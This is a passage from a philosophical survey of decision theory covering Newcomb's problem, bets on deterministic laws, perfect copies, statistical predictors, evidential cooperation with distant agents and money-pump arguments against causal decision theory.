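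The prizes affect which act you lean towards. You can become confident that you will raise your hand in the bet on the laws, and that you will keep it down in the case about 1900. Your credences in the two cases are therefore different by the time you act. Fusco argues that the proof only rules out doing both acts with the same credences.

Her model for this is a choice in New Jersey. You live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. You start out 75 percent confident that you will stay and that she predicted it. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. The more confident you become that you will stay, the better staying looks, and the same is true of going. Skyrms's model of deliberation therefore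 leads you to stay. Fusco would let you do either, since you will be satisfied with whichever you settle on.

The other choice is a Newcomb problem. A predictor put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus whatever she predicted. You should take the bus in this case. An agent with the same initial credences in both cases can therefore stay in one and take the bus in the other.

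The deterministic bets differ from New Jersey, where your starting credences already favor staying in one case and going in the other, the Newcomb problem, in which going is worth $20 and staying $15. The proof shows that no credences favor both acts in the deterministic bets. Fusco holds that keeping your hand down has the higher value in the case about 1900 whatever your credences are. If that is right, the proof implies that no credences give endorsing D the higher value in the bet on the laws, provided you use the same supposition function. Changing your credences is therefore not enough, and you would also have to hold D fixed in one case and H in the other.

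### Letting context decide what stays fixed

McNamara argues that we do vary what we hold fixed. Suppose you decline a bet on heads while a coin is in the air, and it lands heads. Most people agree that if you had accepted, you would have won. They hold fixed how the coin landed, even though it landed after you declined, because the bet depends on the outcome and your accepting wouldn't have affected it.

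McNamara says that the context of a decision raises a question, and that you should hold its answer fixed. Every possible answer must be causally independent of your act and compatible with each of your options. Each answer, together with your act, must settle the outcome. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether D is true, so D keeps its probability of 0.9 and you endorse D. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so you take both boxes.

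Bets on the past raise two questions that compete. McNamara works with a version of Suzie's bet, but the idea is easy to apply to the case about 1900. You could ask whether H is true, and then keeping your hand down dominates. Or you could divide the possibilities like this:

| | D is true | D is false, H is true | Both are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
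| Keep it down | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If D is true, H is true exactly when you raise your hand, which explains the left-hand column. Now neither act dominates. You can't hold fixed both whether D is true and whether H is true, because D and H together rule out keeping your hand down.

McNamara therefore holds fixed only what the two questions have in common, which here is nothing, so every way of ranking the live possibilities by similarity is acceptable. He uses recent results about conditionals to show that, in this situation, your credence that S would obtain if you did A equals the probability of S given A. Your calculation is then the same as the evidentialist's, and you raise your hand. He thus gives up both the single supposition function and the verdict about 1900.

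Elga had suggested a theory of this general kind and warned that it would struggle with choices that combine the two bets. Schwarz's combined bet tests this by having you raise your hand to affirm both D and H, or keep it down to deny that both are true. "Both are true" is incompatible with keeping your hand down, so you can't hold it fixed. You then have to rely on the evidential calculation, which favors denial even when you have strong evidence for D and H. Crossing out what the laws forbid also leads to denial. Allowing impossible worlds lets you affirm what you believe, but by the same reasoning that leads Suzie to choose Bet 1.

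### Is there a decision to make?

Perhaps we shouldn't expect advice about these cases. Sobel argued that someone who faces an infallible predictor can't consistently think that both acts are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson reply that determinism would then rule out choice altogether, since the past and the laws always leave only one act possible.

Joyce's version is more careful. When you decide whether to take an umbrella, you can describe the world as rainy or dry, and either description leaves both options open. Suzie can't describe her situation in a way that leaves both options open, because her winnings depend on the facts that settle what she does. Joyce thinks that an agent who describes her situation in terms of those facts is trying to find out what she will do rather than choosing. He told McNamara that being certain of determinism doesn't by itself stop someone from seeing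 herself as free.

Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about a fact should take away your choice. They describe a case in which each possible state of the world rules out just one of three acts. The first act pays $100, but only in the state that rules it out. Each of the others pays $10 in both states that allow it. Plainly, you have a choice and shouldn't take the first act, however confident you are that you're in the state where it would pay. A theory that excludes deterministic cases can't give this verdict, and one that counts every combination of act and state may recommend the first act.

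Fusco is more sympathetic to Joyce. She reads him as saying that we can ignore the possibilities in which D is true, since the agent has no real alternative in them. She agrees if we take determinism in a hard sense. But if we treat the bet on the laws this way, only the possibilities in which D is false remain, and denying D is right in those. She adds that even if one of your options is impossible, you can still choose which one you will justifiably believe to be impossible.

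Schwarz's combined bet could instead lead us to conclude that some of these cases have no right answer. McNamara has some sympathy with this view when the advice depends on how we describe the problem. He resists it for bets on the past because he finds one option clearly self-defeating. The view is harder to resist for the combined bet, where denying what your evidence supports looks wrong but is certain to succeed.

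### A predictor who uses the laws

A causalist who says Suzie should take Bet 2 because the laws connect her act to the past has to explain why it is still right to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Sandgren and Williamson have a good answer when the predictor is merely reliable. The predictor could then be wrong without any violation of the laws, so they rule out no outcomes and take both boxes.

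Ahmed tries to block this answer by treating a fallible predictor as a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. If those were the states, you would cross out half the outcomes and take one box. Sandgren and Williamson reply that these aren't dependency hypotheses. McNamara likewise refuses to hold the predictor's accuracy fixed, because it plausibly isn't causally independent of your choice. He cites Joyce's view that in a genuine Newcomb problem, you believe you have the power to make the prediction wrong.

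These answers don't cover a better-equipped version of Drescher's predictor. Suppose you are certain that she had a complete snapshot of the past, knew the true deterministic laws and calculated your choice without error. If the million is there, the past and the laws entail that you take one box, so taking both would break the laws. The crossing-out procedure then values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. But if you have the slightest doubt about her equipment, and you cross out only what you are certain the laws forbid, you should go back to taking both. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected to earlier theories on the grounds that such a small change in confidence can't matter so much. Sandgren and Williamson answer that it might, because it can mark the difference between an impossible outcome and an unlikely one.

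McNamara's theory has trouble with this case too. With this predictor, you can also ask whether the laws and her snapshot are as you think they are, and your act has no influence on the answer. If that question is as salient as the contents of the box, the calculation becomes evidential and you take one box. McNamara can say that only the contents are salient, but then his theory's advice depends on what you happen to be attending to.

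Dorr's counterfactuals distinguish the cases more successfully. On his account, Suzie should take Bet 2, because the microscopic past can vary with her choice. Two-boxing is still the better choice, even against this predictor, because the presence of the million can't vary in that way. However, an agent who follows this account loses a dollar on Kment's bet about yesterday.

Kment accepts that his own theory departs from standard causal decision theory in some Newcomb problems, and he restricts the dominance principle to allow for this. The departure can be large. If you are certain that facts beyond your influence determine your choice, his rule has you calculate as an evidentialist, so you take one box even if the predictor is right only 99 percent of the time. If you aren't certain, let w be the weight on the evidential calculation, the same for both acts. One-boxing is ahead by $979,000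 on that calculation and behind by $1,000 on the causal one, so it wins overall when

w × $979,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000

which means that w is more than about 0.001. To take both boxes under this rule, you would have to be almost sure that the past and the laws leave your choice open.

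## Copies, predictors and the source of the correlation

A predictor who works out your choice from the laws of nature also needs a complete description of the past. A perfect copy of you would give her the same answer without the calculation, since it would start in your state and obey the same laws. The correlation between your choice and the copy's clearly comes from your shared history. We can then ask how much history two agents must share before one has a reason to act on the evidence her choice gives about the other.

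### The double and the whiteboard

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the hand belongs to his double in the other half. Whenever he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one at another bird.

Leslie's double throws the second stone, and Leslie agrees that he doesn't cause that throw. But he can make certain that it happens by throwing his own stone. He calls this "quasi-causing", and his double quasi-causes Leslie's throw in the same way. Leslie thinks quasi-causing is as good as causing for getting things done. On his view, someone who wants a bird killed in the other half of the universe can bring that about by killing one in their own half.

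A choice can also ensure that something happened earlier. Suppose a predictor fills Newcomb's boxes by simulating you on a computer, as Drescher's does. If you take both boxes, you ensure that the simulation did too and that the opaque box is empty. So Leslie takes only the opaque box.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gets the same effect without a strange universe. You are a deterministic computer program and want money only for yourself. On Monday someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away, and gives you both exactly the same inputs, including a room with a whiteboard. On Friday each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. You are too far apart for any signal to arrive in time.

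Carlsmith thinks you should obviously send your copy the million rather than keep the thousand. Whatever you write on your whiteboard will also appear on your copy's, and you couldn't make the two boards differ even for a $10 million prize. In the same way, you and your copy will make the same choice about the money, so you will either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. In this sense, he says, you control what your copy does.

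Carlsmith supports the word "control" by reversing a familiar argument against free will. Your state on Monday, together with your program, already fixed what you would do on Friday. If you were free on Friday, the argument goes, you would be free to choose what your Monday state leads to, and nobody is free to choose that. Carlsmith holds that you are free on Friday and accepts that you can therefore choose what your Monday state leads to, much as Drescher did about his raised hand. Your choice doesn't change what happened on Monday, but in a deterministic world it doesn't change what was going to happen later either, and we still say that people control parts of the future.

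He also objects to how causal decision theory calculates expected value. If you are 99 percent sure that your copy will keep the thousand, then under the theory sending the million is worth $10,000 and keeping the thousand is worth $11,000. But if you sent the million, you would expect to get $1,000,000.

### The causalist's answer

A causalist can say that the $10,000 is one side of a comparison, not a forecast. The comparison holds your copy's act fixed because you cannot affect that act. Lewis thought you should keep the thousand however alike the two players are and however certain they are that they will decide alike.

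Carlsmith's appeal to impossible outcomes also faces an objection from one of his readers, that a fixed program has only one possible output. If the program keeps the thousand, then both of you sending the money is as impossible as only one of you sending it. Carlsmith can reply that you know in advance that the mismatches are impossible, but you don't yet know which of the matching outcomes is impossible. This difference is real, but it concerns what you know, so it will mainly persuade people who already think that evidence should guide the choice.

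Some causalists could agree with him about this case. Sandgren and Williamson would presumably exclude the possibilities in which perfect deterministic twins choose differently, and so would send the money. But a slight doubt about whether the copy is perfect could reverse their advice, as with the predictor who uses the laws.

Leslie attacks the dominance argument itself by replacing the double with an actor who tries to imitate you as you press a button, and who occasionally slips. In the usual table, you still do better by defecting whatever the actor does. But nobody should follow the table here, because which button you press affects which one the actor presses. Following it would be the same mistake as the student made in thinking that studying was pointless, and Leslie thinks ignoring quasi-causing is that mistake too. But the causalist has a reason to treat the actor differently from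 a copy in another room. If you had pressed the other button, the actor would have done so too, while on the standard reading of counterfactuals the copy would not.

### When the match is imperfect

Carlsmith gradually weakens the match between you and your copy. Perhaps the copying introduces small errors, or you get a blue hat and your copy gets a red one. The hats probably don't matter. Now suppose you see a light that means your copy has already chosen, but your copy sees no such light. This could matter more, because some agents who see the light will think they may as well keep the thousand. The question is then whether what you do after seeing the light is still evidence of what your copy did without seeing it.

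One way to test a correlation is to try to break it. Leslie imagines having played Newcomb's problem twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could, with a predictor who was right every time. Carlsmith imagines practice rounds with play money, in which you reach for one box and then lunge for the other. If the prediction matches whatever you do, whatever your reason for doing it, it is very natural to feel that you decide what the box contains. Carlsmith admits that the feeling fades when the match is less robust, as with two slightly different copies, who would probably start to act differently as soon as they began experimenting like this. He still thinks that the correlation that matters is the one that holds when real money is at stake.

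Carlsmith applies the same test to the smoking lesion. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and you could live many practice lives, choosing each time whether to smoke. If the correlation survived, you could abstain a million times in a row and be born without the lesion every time, even though half the population has it. In that case, he isn't sure that abstaining would be so foolish. More plausibly, the correlation would disappear once you started experimenting. But he expects the same to happen in many versions of Newcomb's problem and the twins' dilemma. The test therefore separates robust correlations from fragile ones, and this division doesn't neatly match the one between the usual examples.

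Leslie would act on much weaker correlations. Suppose the computer that models you is wrong 8 percent of the time because its power supply is irregular. You would still have a strong reason to cooperate with it. Now suppose another computer is wrong equally often because its model of you is crude. Leslie thinks this difference should not affect your choice, and the second computer is much more like an ordinary person who resembles you. In Newcomb's problem, he would still take one box if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time.

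On Leslie's view, you can quasi-cause behavior, but not the shared factors that produce it. If a gene makes people smoke and also gives them a disease, then by smoking you might tend to ensure that your identical twin smokes, but not that your twin gets the disease. This gives the popular answer about smoking, but it is hard to see what justifies it. Your smoking is evidence about your twin's smoking only because it is evidence about the gene you share. It is therefore at least as strong evidence about the gene as about your twin's behavior, yet Leslie asks you to act only on the evidence about behavior.

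### How alike do two players have to be?

Cooperation has been easy to justify in the Prisoner's Dilemmas so far because the bonus for defecting was tiny. In Leslie's extreme version, defecting adds one minute of freedom to a possible million. An evidentialist should then cooperate if the chance that the players act alike is more than 0.5000005.

With more ordinary payoffs, she needs much better evidence. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Let s be the chance that the other player acts as she does, whichever act she chooses.

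Cooperate: 3 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = 3s

Defect: 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Cooperating is better only when 7s > 5, that is, when s is greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent. A player who is right about her partner 60 percent of the time should therefore defect, even though 60 percent was enough for Leslie.

The figure also assumes that s is the same for both acts. If you think the other player is at least 50% likely to cooperate even given that you defect, then defecting is worth at least 3, and cooperating can't be worth more than that, however alike the two of you are.

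It isn't obvious what could make you 71 percent confident that a stranger will choose as you do. The statistician Radford Neal gives a useful example in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, face a Prisoner's Dilemma and know little about each other except that they belong to the same population. Alice doesn't know what fraction of that population cooperates, but her own choice is one more observation. If she cooperates, she should slightly raise her estimate of that fraction, and with it her confidence that Sue cooperates.

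Suppose Alice's starting knowledge is equivalent to having watched n people, half of whom cooperated. The chance that Sue acts as she does is then

(n/2 + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

If n is just under 1,000, this is slightly more than 0.5005, so one observation is enough to justify cooperating when the payoffs are like Newcomb's. But it exceeds 5/7 only if n is less than 4/3. Even if Alice starts out thinking every fraction is equally likely (n = 2), her own choice makes her only 67 percent confident that Sue will choose the same.

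Suppose instead that Alice knows that 83 percent of the population make the same choice, but not which one. Whatever she does, she can infer that she is probably in the majority and that Sue probably is too. The chance that they match is 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72 percent, which is just enough. If Alice also learned that the majority defects, the correlation would vanish, because Sue would have an 83 percent chance of defecting whatever Alice did. So Alice needs evidence that people like her choose alike, without evidence of which choice they make. A record of how often past pairs matched would be enough if it left out what they chose.

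Alice also knows much about her own reasoning, and this knowledge can screen off her choice from Sue's, as in the tickle defense. Neal quotes Ahmed's reply that the two may share a way of deliberating, and that Alice learns what it will lead her to choose only by deciding. This shows that some correlation can survive self-knowledge, but not that enough survives to reach 5/7.

### Predicting from statistics

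Many philosophers regard Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Neal argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could set one up today. She would sort people into groups by facts such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course and how large their brains are, and estimate how many people in each group take one box. Here is one of his examples:

| | Share of population | Take one box |
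|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 80% | 5% |
| Smaller group | 20% | 55% |

If she predicts the more common choice in each group, she correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. She can raise the first rate and lower the second until both are 77 percent by predicting one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14 percent of the larger group.

Neal's predictor has to get her estimates by watching people who believe the problem is real, so she lies to an early sample about her past successes and adjusts the accuracy she claims until it matches the accuracy she can achieve. After that she can tell people the truth. A little evidence suggests that this could work. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices. No such program existed, but a simple rule based on the same people's earlier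 answers would have been right about 70 percent of the time. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule after seeing the choices.

The correlation depends on what you know and what the predictor knows. Suppose the predictor asks a contestant only whether he is a philosophy student. He is, and he knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. He can work out before he decides that the opaque box is probably empty, and his decision tells him nothing more about what is in it. If he didn't know which group he was in, the full correlation would remain.

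Examining you beforehand helps the predictor because it can reveal facts you probably don't know, such as your brain volume or which variants of certain genes you have. If she uses these facts, you can't use them to anticipate her prediction. But you may still know things about yourself that she can't see, such as an odd religious upbringing or a clever argument that has just occurred to you. In one of Neal's models, the predictor is right 70 percent of the time overall, and you have a trait she can't detect that only 20 percent of people share. Your confidence in her prediction should drop to 56 percent. With Newcomb's payoffs, that would still be enough for an evidentialist to take one box.

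### The impersonal problem

Neal thinks you should take both boxes when the prediction rests on statistics like these. To make this more intuitive, he describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes no individual predictions. Suppose she has studied Toronto's adults. If most of them would take one box, she puts a million dollars in everyone's opaque box, and if most would take two, she leaves everyone's empty. You are a typical Torontonian, and you know that 80 percent of the city makes the same choice, but not which choice.

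If you take one box, you should be 80 percent confident that most people do and that the million is there. An evidentialist therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But your choice doesn't affect what most people in Toronto choose, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way. You leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if most people take one box, and with $1,000 instead of nothing if most take both.

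Neal also describes a lesion that works through deliberation and so escapes the tickle defense. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but people with the lesion tend to adopt a decision rule that tells them to smoke. Neal thinks you should smoke here too, because otherwise you would be choosing a rule you consider irrational on the grounds that irrational people tend to be healthier.

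Neal then argues that the standard problem differs from these cases mainly in being harder to picture. His example is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which church they attend and which books they have read. A predictor there is right 80 percent of the time. She might be using church records, library loans or bowling scores, and you don't know how any of these is connected with your choice. Neal says that if you knew the whole causal story, you would see that you should take both boxes, whatever the story was, so you should take both even without knowing it. He suspects that people take one box because the causes are too complicated for them to imagine.

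A one-boxer will object to the last step, which is dominance reasoning again. Your choice is evidence about which causal story is true, so she won't agree that you can decide by going through the stories one at a time. Ahmed makes this reply to a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, in which a gene lets the predictor know what you will do, and you can pay $500 to find out which variant you have. Pollock says you would take both boxes after either result, so you should save your money and take both now. Ahmed answers that your choice is evidence about the box before the test but not after it, so it can be rational to choose differently before and after the test.

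This reply implies that an evidentialist should sometimes avoid information because she knows that she would act sensibly on it. Neal suggests a slightly different problem, that an evidentialist with the new kind of lesion would pay for a test and then smoke whatever it showed. With the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, she should refuse the test even if it is free. Suppose that the two variants are equally common and that taking the test isn't evidence about which one she has. Once she knows the result she will take both boxes, so she can expect $501,000 on average if she takes the test. If the predictor is right 80 percent of the time, she can expect $800,000 by refusing the test and taking one box.

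The impersonal problem is the strongest argument for taking two boxes when the correlation comes from group membership, because it shows that the correlation results from your ignorance about the group. Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma between strangers is also a case of this kind. Sue may be a fair model of Alice, but she is just as good a model of every other embezzler like them, so Alice's own choice gives her evidence about embezzlers in general. A perfect twin is different because there is no wider population for your choice to be evidence about.

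### When you might be the simulation

Neal argues that a predictor could not be right 99.99 percent of the time using statistics alone. She would have to foresee the choices of people who waver, which may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. She would need very detailed measurements of each person's brain, but no two brains are alike at that level of detail, so she would have no earlier cases to compare them with. Neal concludes that the predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts and the room they are thinking in.

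Nobody can make such a copy of a person now, and perhaps nobody ever will. Quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact state without disturbing it, and we don't know whether thoughts depend on that level of detail. A predictor could copy a computer program perfectly, but Neal sets that case aside, partly because he isn't sure that running the same program twice would produce two conscious beings.

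Suppose the predictor can simulate people well enough. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together, not on what it is made of. On this view, an accurate simulation of you is conscious and has the same thoughts about the boxes as you do. So while deliberating, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. Carlsmith points out that the simulation has to share this uncertainty. If it knew it was the simulation, it could take one box while the real person took both, and the prediction would fail.

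Your choice now has different effects depending on who you are. Here is what the real person gains or loses if you take one box instead of two:

| | You are the real person | You are the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of taking one box | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

If you are real, the prediction already exists, and you only give up the thousand. If you are the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and she will put in the million because of what you do. With a credence of 1/2 in each, the expected gain from taking one box is

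0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This calculation is causal because it uses the same credence for both acts and counts only what each act would bring about. The result doesn't depend on how accurate the simulation is, because the difference between the two acts is the same whatever the other version of you does. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever your credence that you are the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001, so it doesn't have to be 1/2.

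An evidentialist also takes one box, and if the simulation is nearly perfect, she calculates the gain as almost $999,000. The causal figure is half that because it includes the effect of only one of the two versions' choices.

Neal's argument works only if the simulation cares about the real person's money. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off after its choice, so the simulation can't spend any money itself. If it cares only about its own future, nothing you do as the simulation would matter to you, so you should choose as if you were the real person. A causalist would then take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the real person's and it is never sure that it isn't that person.

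Carlsmith finds this approach perfectly coherent, but he thinks his twins show why it can't rescue causal decision theory. The twins are selfish by stipulation, so a causalist will tell you to keep the thousand even if you don't know which twin you are. And you can know which one you are, for example from the color of your hat, without weakening the correlation much. Neal could accept both points and say that selfish twins should keep their money, but then he has to defend the verdict that Carlsmith finds crazy.

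The argument also doesn't apply if accurate predictions are possible without a conscious simulation. We can predict with near certainty that a friend won't burn her house down for a dollar, and we don't need to simulate her thoughts. Neal's point about people who waver explains why choices in Newcomb's problem are harder to predict, but a population with few waverers might be almost as easy to predict. If a simulation isn't conscious, you know you aren't the simulation, and Neal would treat the prediction like one based on statistics and take both boxes. A functional decision theorist takes one box whether or not the simulated computation has experiences.

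If a predictor runs several simulations of you, it is a mistake to treat all the versions of you as one person. Suppose she runs three, each of which can randomize independently, and goes by the majority. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983 and both boxes otherwise. If one simulation takes both boxes, the other two will almost always outvote it, so the million is rarely lost, and the real person occasionally gets an extra $1,000. This policy beats always taking one box by eight cents on average, which shows that identical agents can do better by allowing their choices to differ.

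### Voters and distant strangers

A weak correlation matters more when it connects you with many people. Leslie applies his idea to voting. If all Democrats were exactly like you in everything that affects whether they vote, and the world were deterministic, staying in bed would ensure that your party got no votes. Real Democrats are much less alike, but if each of 3 million Democrats is 0.01 percentage points more likely to vote given that you do, you should expect 300 more votes from them if you vote than if you don't.

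But Leslie points out that some Republicans are like you too. If 2 million of them are half as strongly correlated with you, your getting up to vote is also evidence of 100 extra votes for the other side. Neal regards voting as another impersonal problem. He thinks you shouldn't bother to vote if, as is usually assumed, you care only about the result.

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld extended this kind of reasoning to agents so far away that we will never interact with them. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but care about different things. If you give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they give some weight to yours. You might then all do better than if each of you pursued only your own aims, even though no one ever sends or receives anything. Later writers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

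The arithmetic is the same as for voters. Suppose that helping costs you 1 unit, and that each of n distant agents who helps benefits you by b units. If your helping raises the probability that each of them helps by d, an evidentialist should help when

n × b × d > 1

With a billion such agents and a d of one in a million, she should help if b is more than 0.001.

Nobody can measure d, because distant agents will never supply any data. You can check a predictor's record, and you could in principle survey voters, but here you would have to estimate the correlation from general ideas about how minds work. You would also have to guess what these agents value, how many of them there are and what compromise they would settle on. As with the Republicans, some of the agents who reason like you may do things you would hate.

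Your reasons for helping narrow the group further. If you help because you have thought through an argument like Oesterheld's, your choice is mainly evidence about other agents who have done the same. Agents who help out of habit or kindness will do so anyway. Price and Liu made a similar point about the smoker who quits only to lower her chance of cancer. A functional decision theorist may recognize an even smaller group, since she counts only distant agents running something close enough to her own computation. A causalist sees no reason to help unless she already cares about what these agents value.

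The same reasoning applies to people in the past. Carlsmith imagines reading about prison camps in the First World War and hoping that the guards were as kind as the evidence allows. If your kindness is weakly correlated with theirs, being kinder today would be evidence that they were kinder then. An evidentialist who cooperates with distant agents must accept this reasoning even though the guards are dead. She can object only that the correlation is too weak to be worth acting on, which may well be true because there were far fewer guards than there are distant agents.

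## Whether the agent who ends up richer chose better

Nobody will ever be able to count the gains from cooperating with distant agents, but the winnings in Newcomb's problem are easy to count. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000. One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Written out as an argument, the taunt goes like this:

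1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get more money on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see this before choosing.
3. The players care only about money.
4. So taking one box foreseeably does better by the players' own standard.
5. So causal decision theory recommends an option that foreseeably does worse.

Causalists accept the first three steps and object to the fourth. In Joyce's version of the objection, as summarized in *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018), the two groups faced different options. A typical one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and a typical two-boxer chose between nothing and $1,000. Everyone in either group would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Joyce thinks rationality requires only that you make the best of the options you actually have.

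Gibbard and Harper answered that if someone is good at predicting behavior and rewards people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. This explains how one-boxers could be both rich and irrational, but it assumes that they are irrational.

### Whose winnings to compare

Neal points out that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whether cooperators do better depends on which people you compare. Suppose there are two equally large groups of embezzlers, and each embezzler plays against someone from the same group. In one group 90 percent cooperate, and in the other 10 percent do. With Lewis's payoffs, the averages are:

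| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Mostly uncooperative group | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| Everyone | $820,000 | $181,000 |

Overall, cooperators are far richer, because most of them belong to the cooperative group. But within each group, defectors get $1,000 more. Neal thinks you should defect, since you can't choose your group.

The smoking lesion raises the same issue. In the earlier population of 1,600, abstainers were much better off on average than smokers, but few people conclude that you should abstain. Evidentialists who use the tickle defense say you should compare yourself only with people who have the same urge. A causalist can ask why one-boxers shouldn't likewise be compared only with people whose box had the same contents. The evidentialist will answer that you can feel the urge but can't see into the box, and that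 the comparison should be among people who share your evidence, not among people who share circumstances you can't observe.

Neither standard is neutral between the two theories. Jeffrey's formula estimates the average winnings of people who do an act, and the causal formula estimates what the same people would win if they acted differently. Sjölander adds that both standards rate acts, so neither can directly measure how well a decision theory performs.

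We also can't require a good decision theory to make you rich in every situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that someone could always set up a problem that rewards people just for using a rival theory. A one-boxer can reply that Newcomb's predictor is concerned only with which boxes you take, whatever theory you use. But this brings back the question of what would have happened if you had taken different boxes.

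### Acts, dispositions and policies

Some of the disagreement disappears once we say whether we are assessing an act, a disposition or a policy. An act is something you do on one occasion. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, which other people may detect and respond to before you act. A policy is a rule for many occasions or many people, which we can judge by its overall results.

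A causalist can approve of the disposition to take one box while disapproving of the act. Suppose it is Monday and the predictor will examine you on Friday. If you train yourself to take one box before then, she will be 99 percent likely to predict that choice. The training helps cause the prediction and raises your expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so a causalist should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it.

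If the predictor examined you last Friday, training yourself now can't affect what she put in the box and can only lead you to leave $1,000 behind. Neal requires that players have plenty of time to think after the predictor fills the boxes, because thinking before then might influence her. Training doesn't help with a twin in another room either, since nothing you do to yourself affects the twin.

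On the resulting position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a rational person prepares for Newcomb's problem by cultivating the disposition to take one box, and then freely acts irrationally when she takes it. Someone who failed to prepare may have made a mistake, but it is still rational for her to take both boxes in her present situation. MacAskill assesses acts and dispositions separately in much the same way, while Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation.

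A causalist can agree that the one-boxers' wealth shows they have a useful disposition. To object to two-boxing on this basis, her opponent has to add that an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. This is a substantial claim that the one-boxers' wealth doesn't establish.

### Selling boxes to a causalist

The argument from wealth would be harder to answer if causalists chose to lose money when they could have kept it. They don't do this in Newcomb's problem, because a causalist who expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore designed a different problem.

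A seller offers you two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and you have no way of randomizing that she can't foresee. Whichever box you buy has a 25 percent chance of containing the $3, so your average loss is

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

An evidentialist buys nothing. A causalist thinks about what is already in the boxes. At most one of them is empty, because the seller can't have predicted that you would buy both. Your credences that each box contains money must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The causalist values that box at

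0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, and she buys it. As soon as she has paid, she thinks it is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a Dutch book, a series of deals that someone accepts one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causalist knows that she will otherwise buy a box and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so she pays the $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

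The seller needs to be only slightly better than chance at guessing which box the causalist will buy, which weakens any objection that nobody could predict the causalist well enough. If the seller is right 60 percent of the time, she can put in $2.25 instead of $3. The causalist then values one of the boxes at 12.5 cents or more above its price, and the seller makes 10 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020, winning 61 percent more often than it lost. A seller could also predict a deterministic computer program perfectly if she had its source code.

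The causalist could toss a coin to choose a box. But a causalist never strictly prefers tossing it, so some won't. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who watches for coin tosses and empties both boxes if she sees one. Tossing a coin would then cause a loss, so a causalist chooses without one and is predictable again.

Neal suspects that such rules amount to forbidding causal reasoning. Whatever the buyer decides, she immediately regrets it, so she may keep changing her mind until her choice is effectively random. He leaves open whether this makes the seller's scheme impossible.

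Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that the average loss of $0.25 won't persuade everyone, because the two sides disagree about what to expect from an act. The causalist can also repeat her answer to the argument from wealth. If the seller correctly predicted that you would buy nothing, each box contains $3, and you could have made $2 by buying either one.

The guaranteed loss is harder to dismiss, since we don't need probabilities to see that paying $0.20 is worse than refusing both offers. But the causalist can't commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, even an evidentialist would pay on Monday if she knew she would reason causally on Tuesday. In the Dutch book, the causalist pays to stop herself from doing something she will consider rational when the time comes. I think this is a real embarrassment for her, although it doesn't show that Tuesday's purchase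 is a mistake.

Evidentialists can lose money to an opponent too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an artificial agent that trades shares and assigns a 0.4 percent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read the agent's code blackmails it with a message like the letter about termites. An evidential agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. The researcher can therefore extract large sums when there is no scandal, which is much the more likely case.

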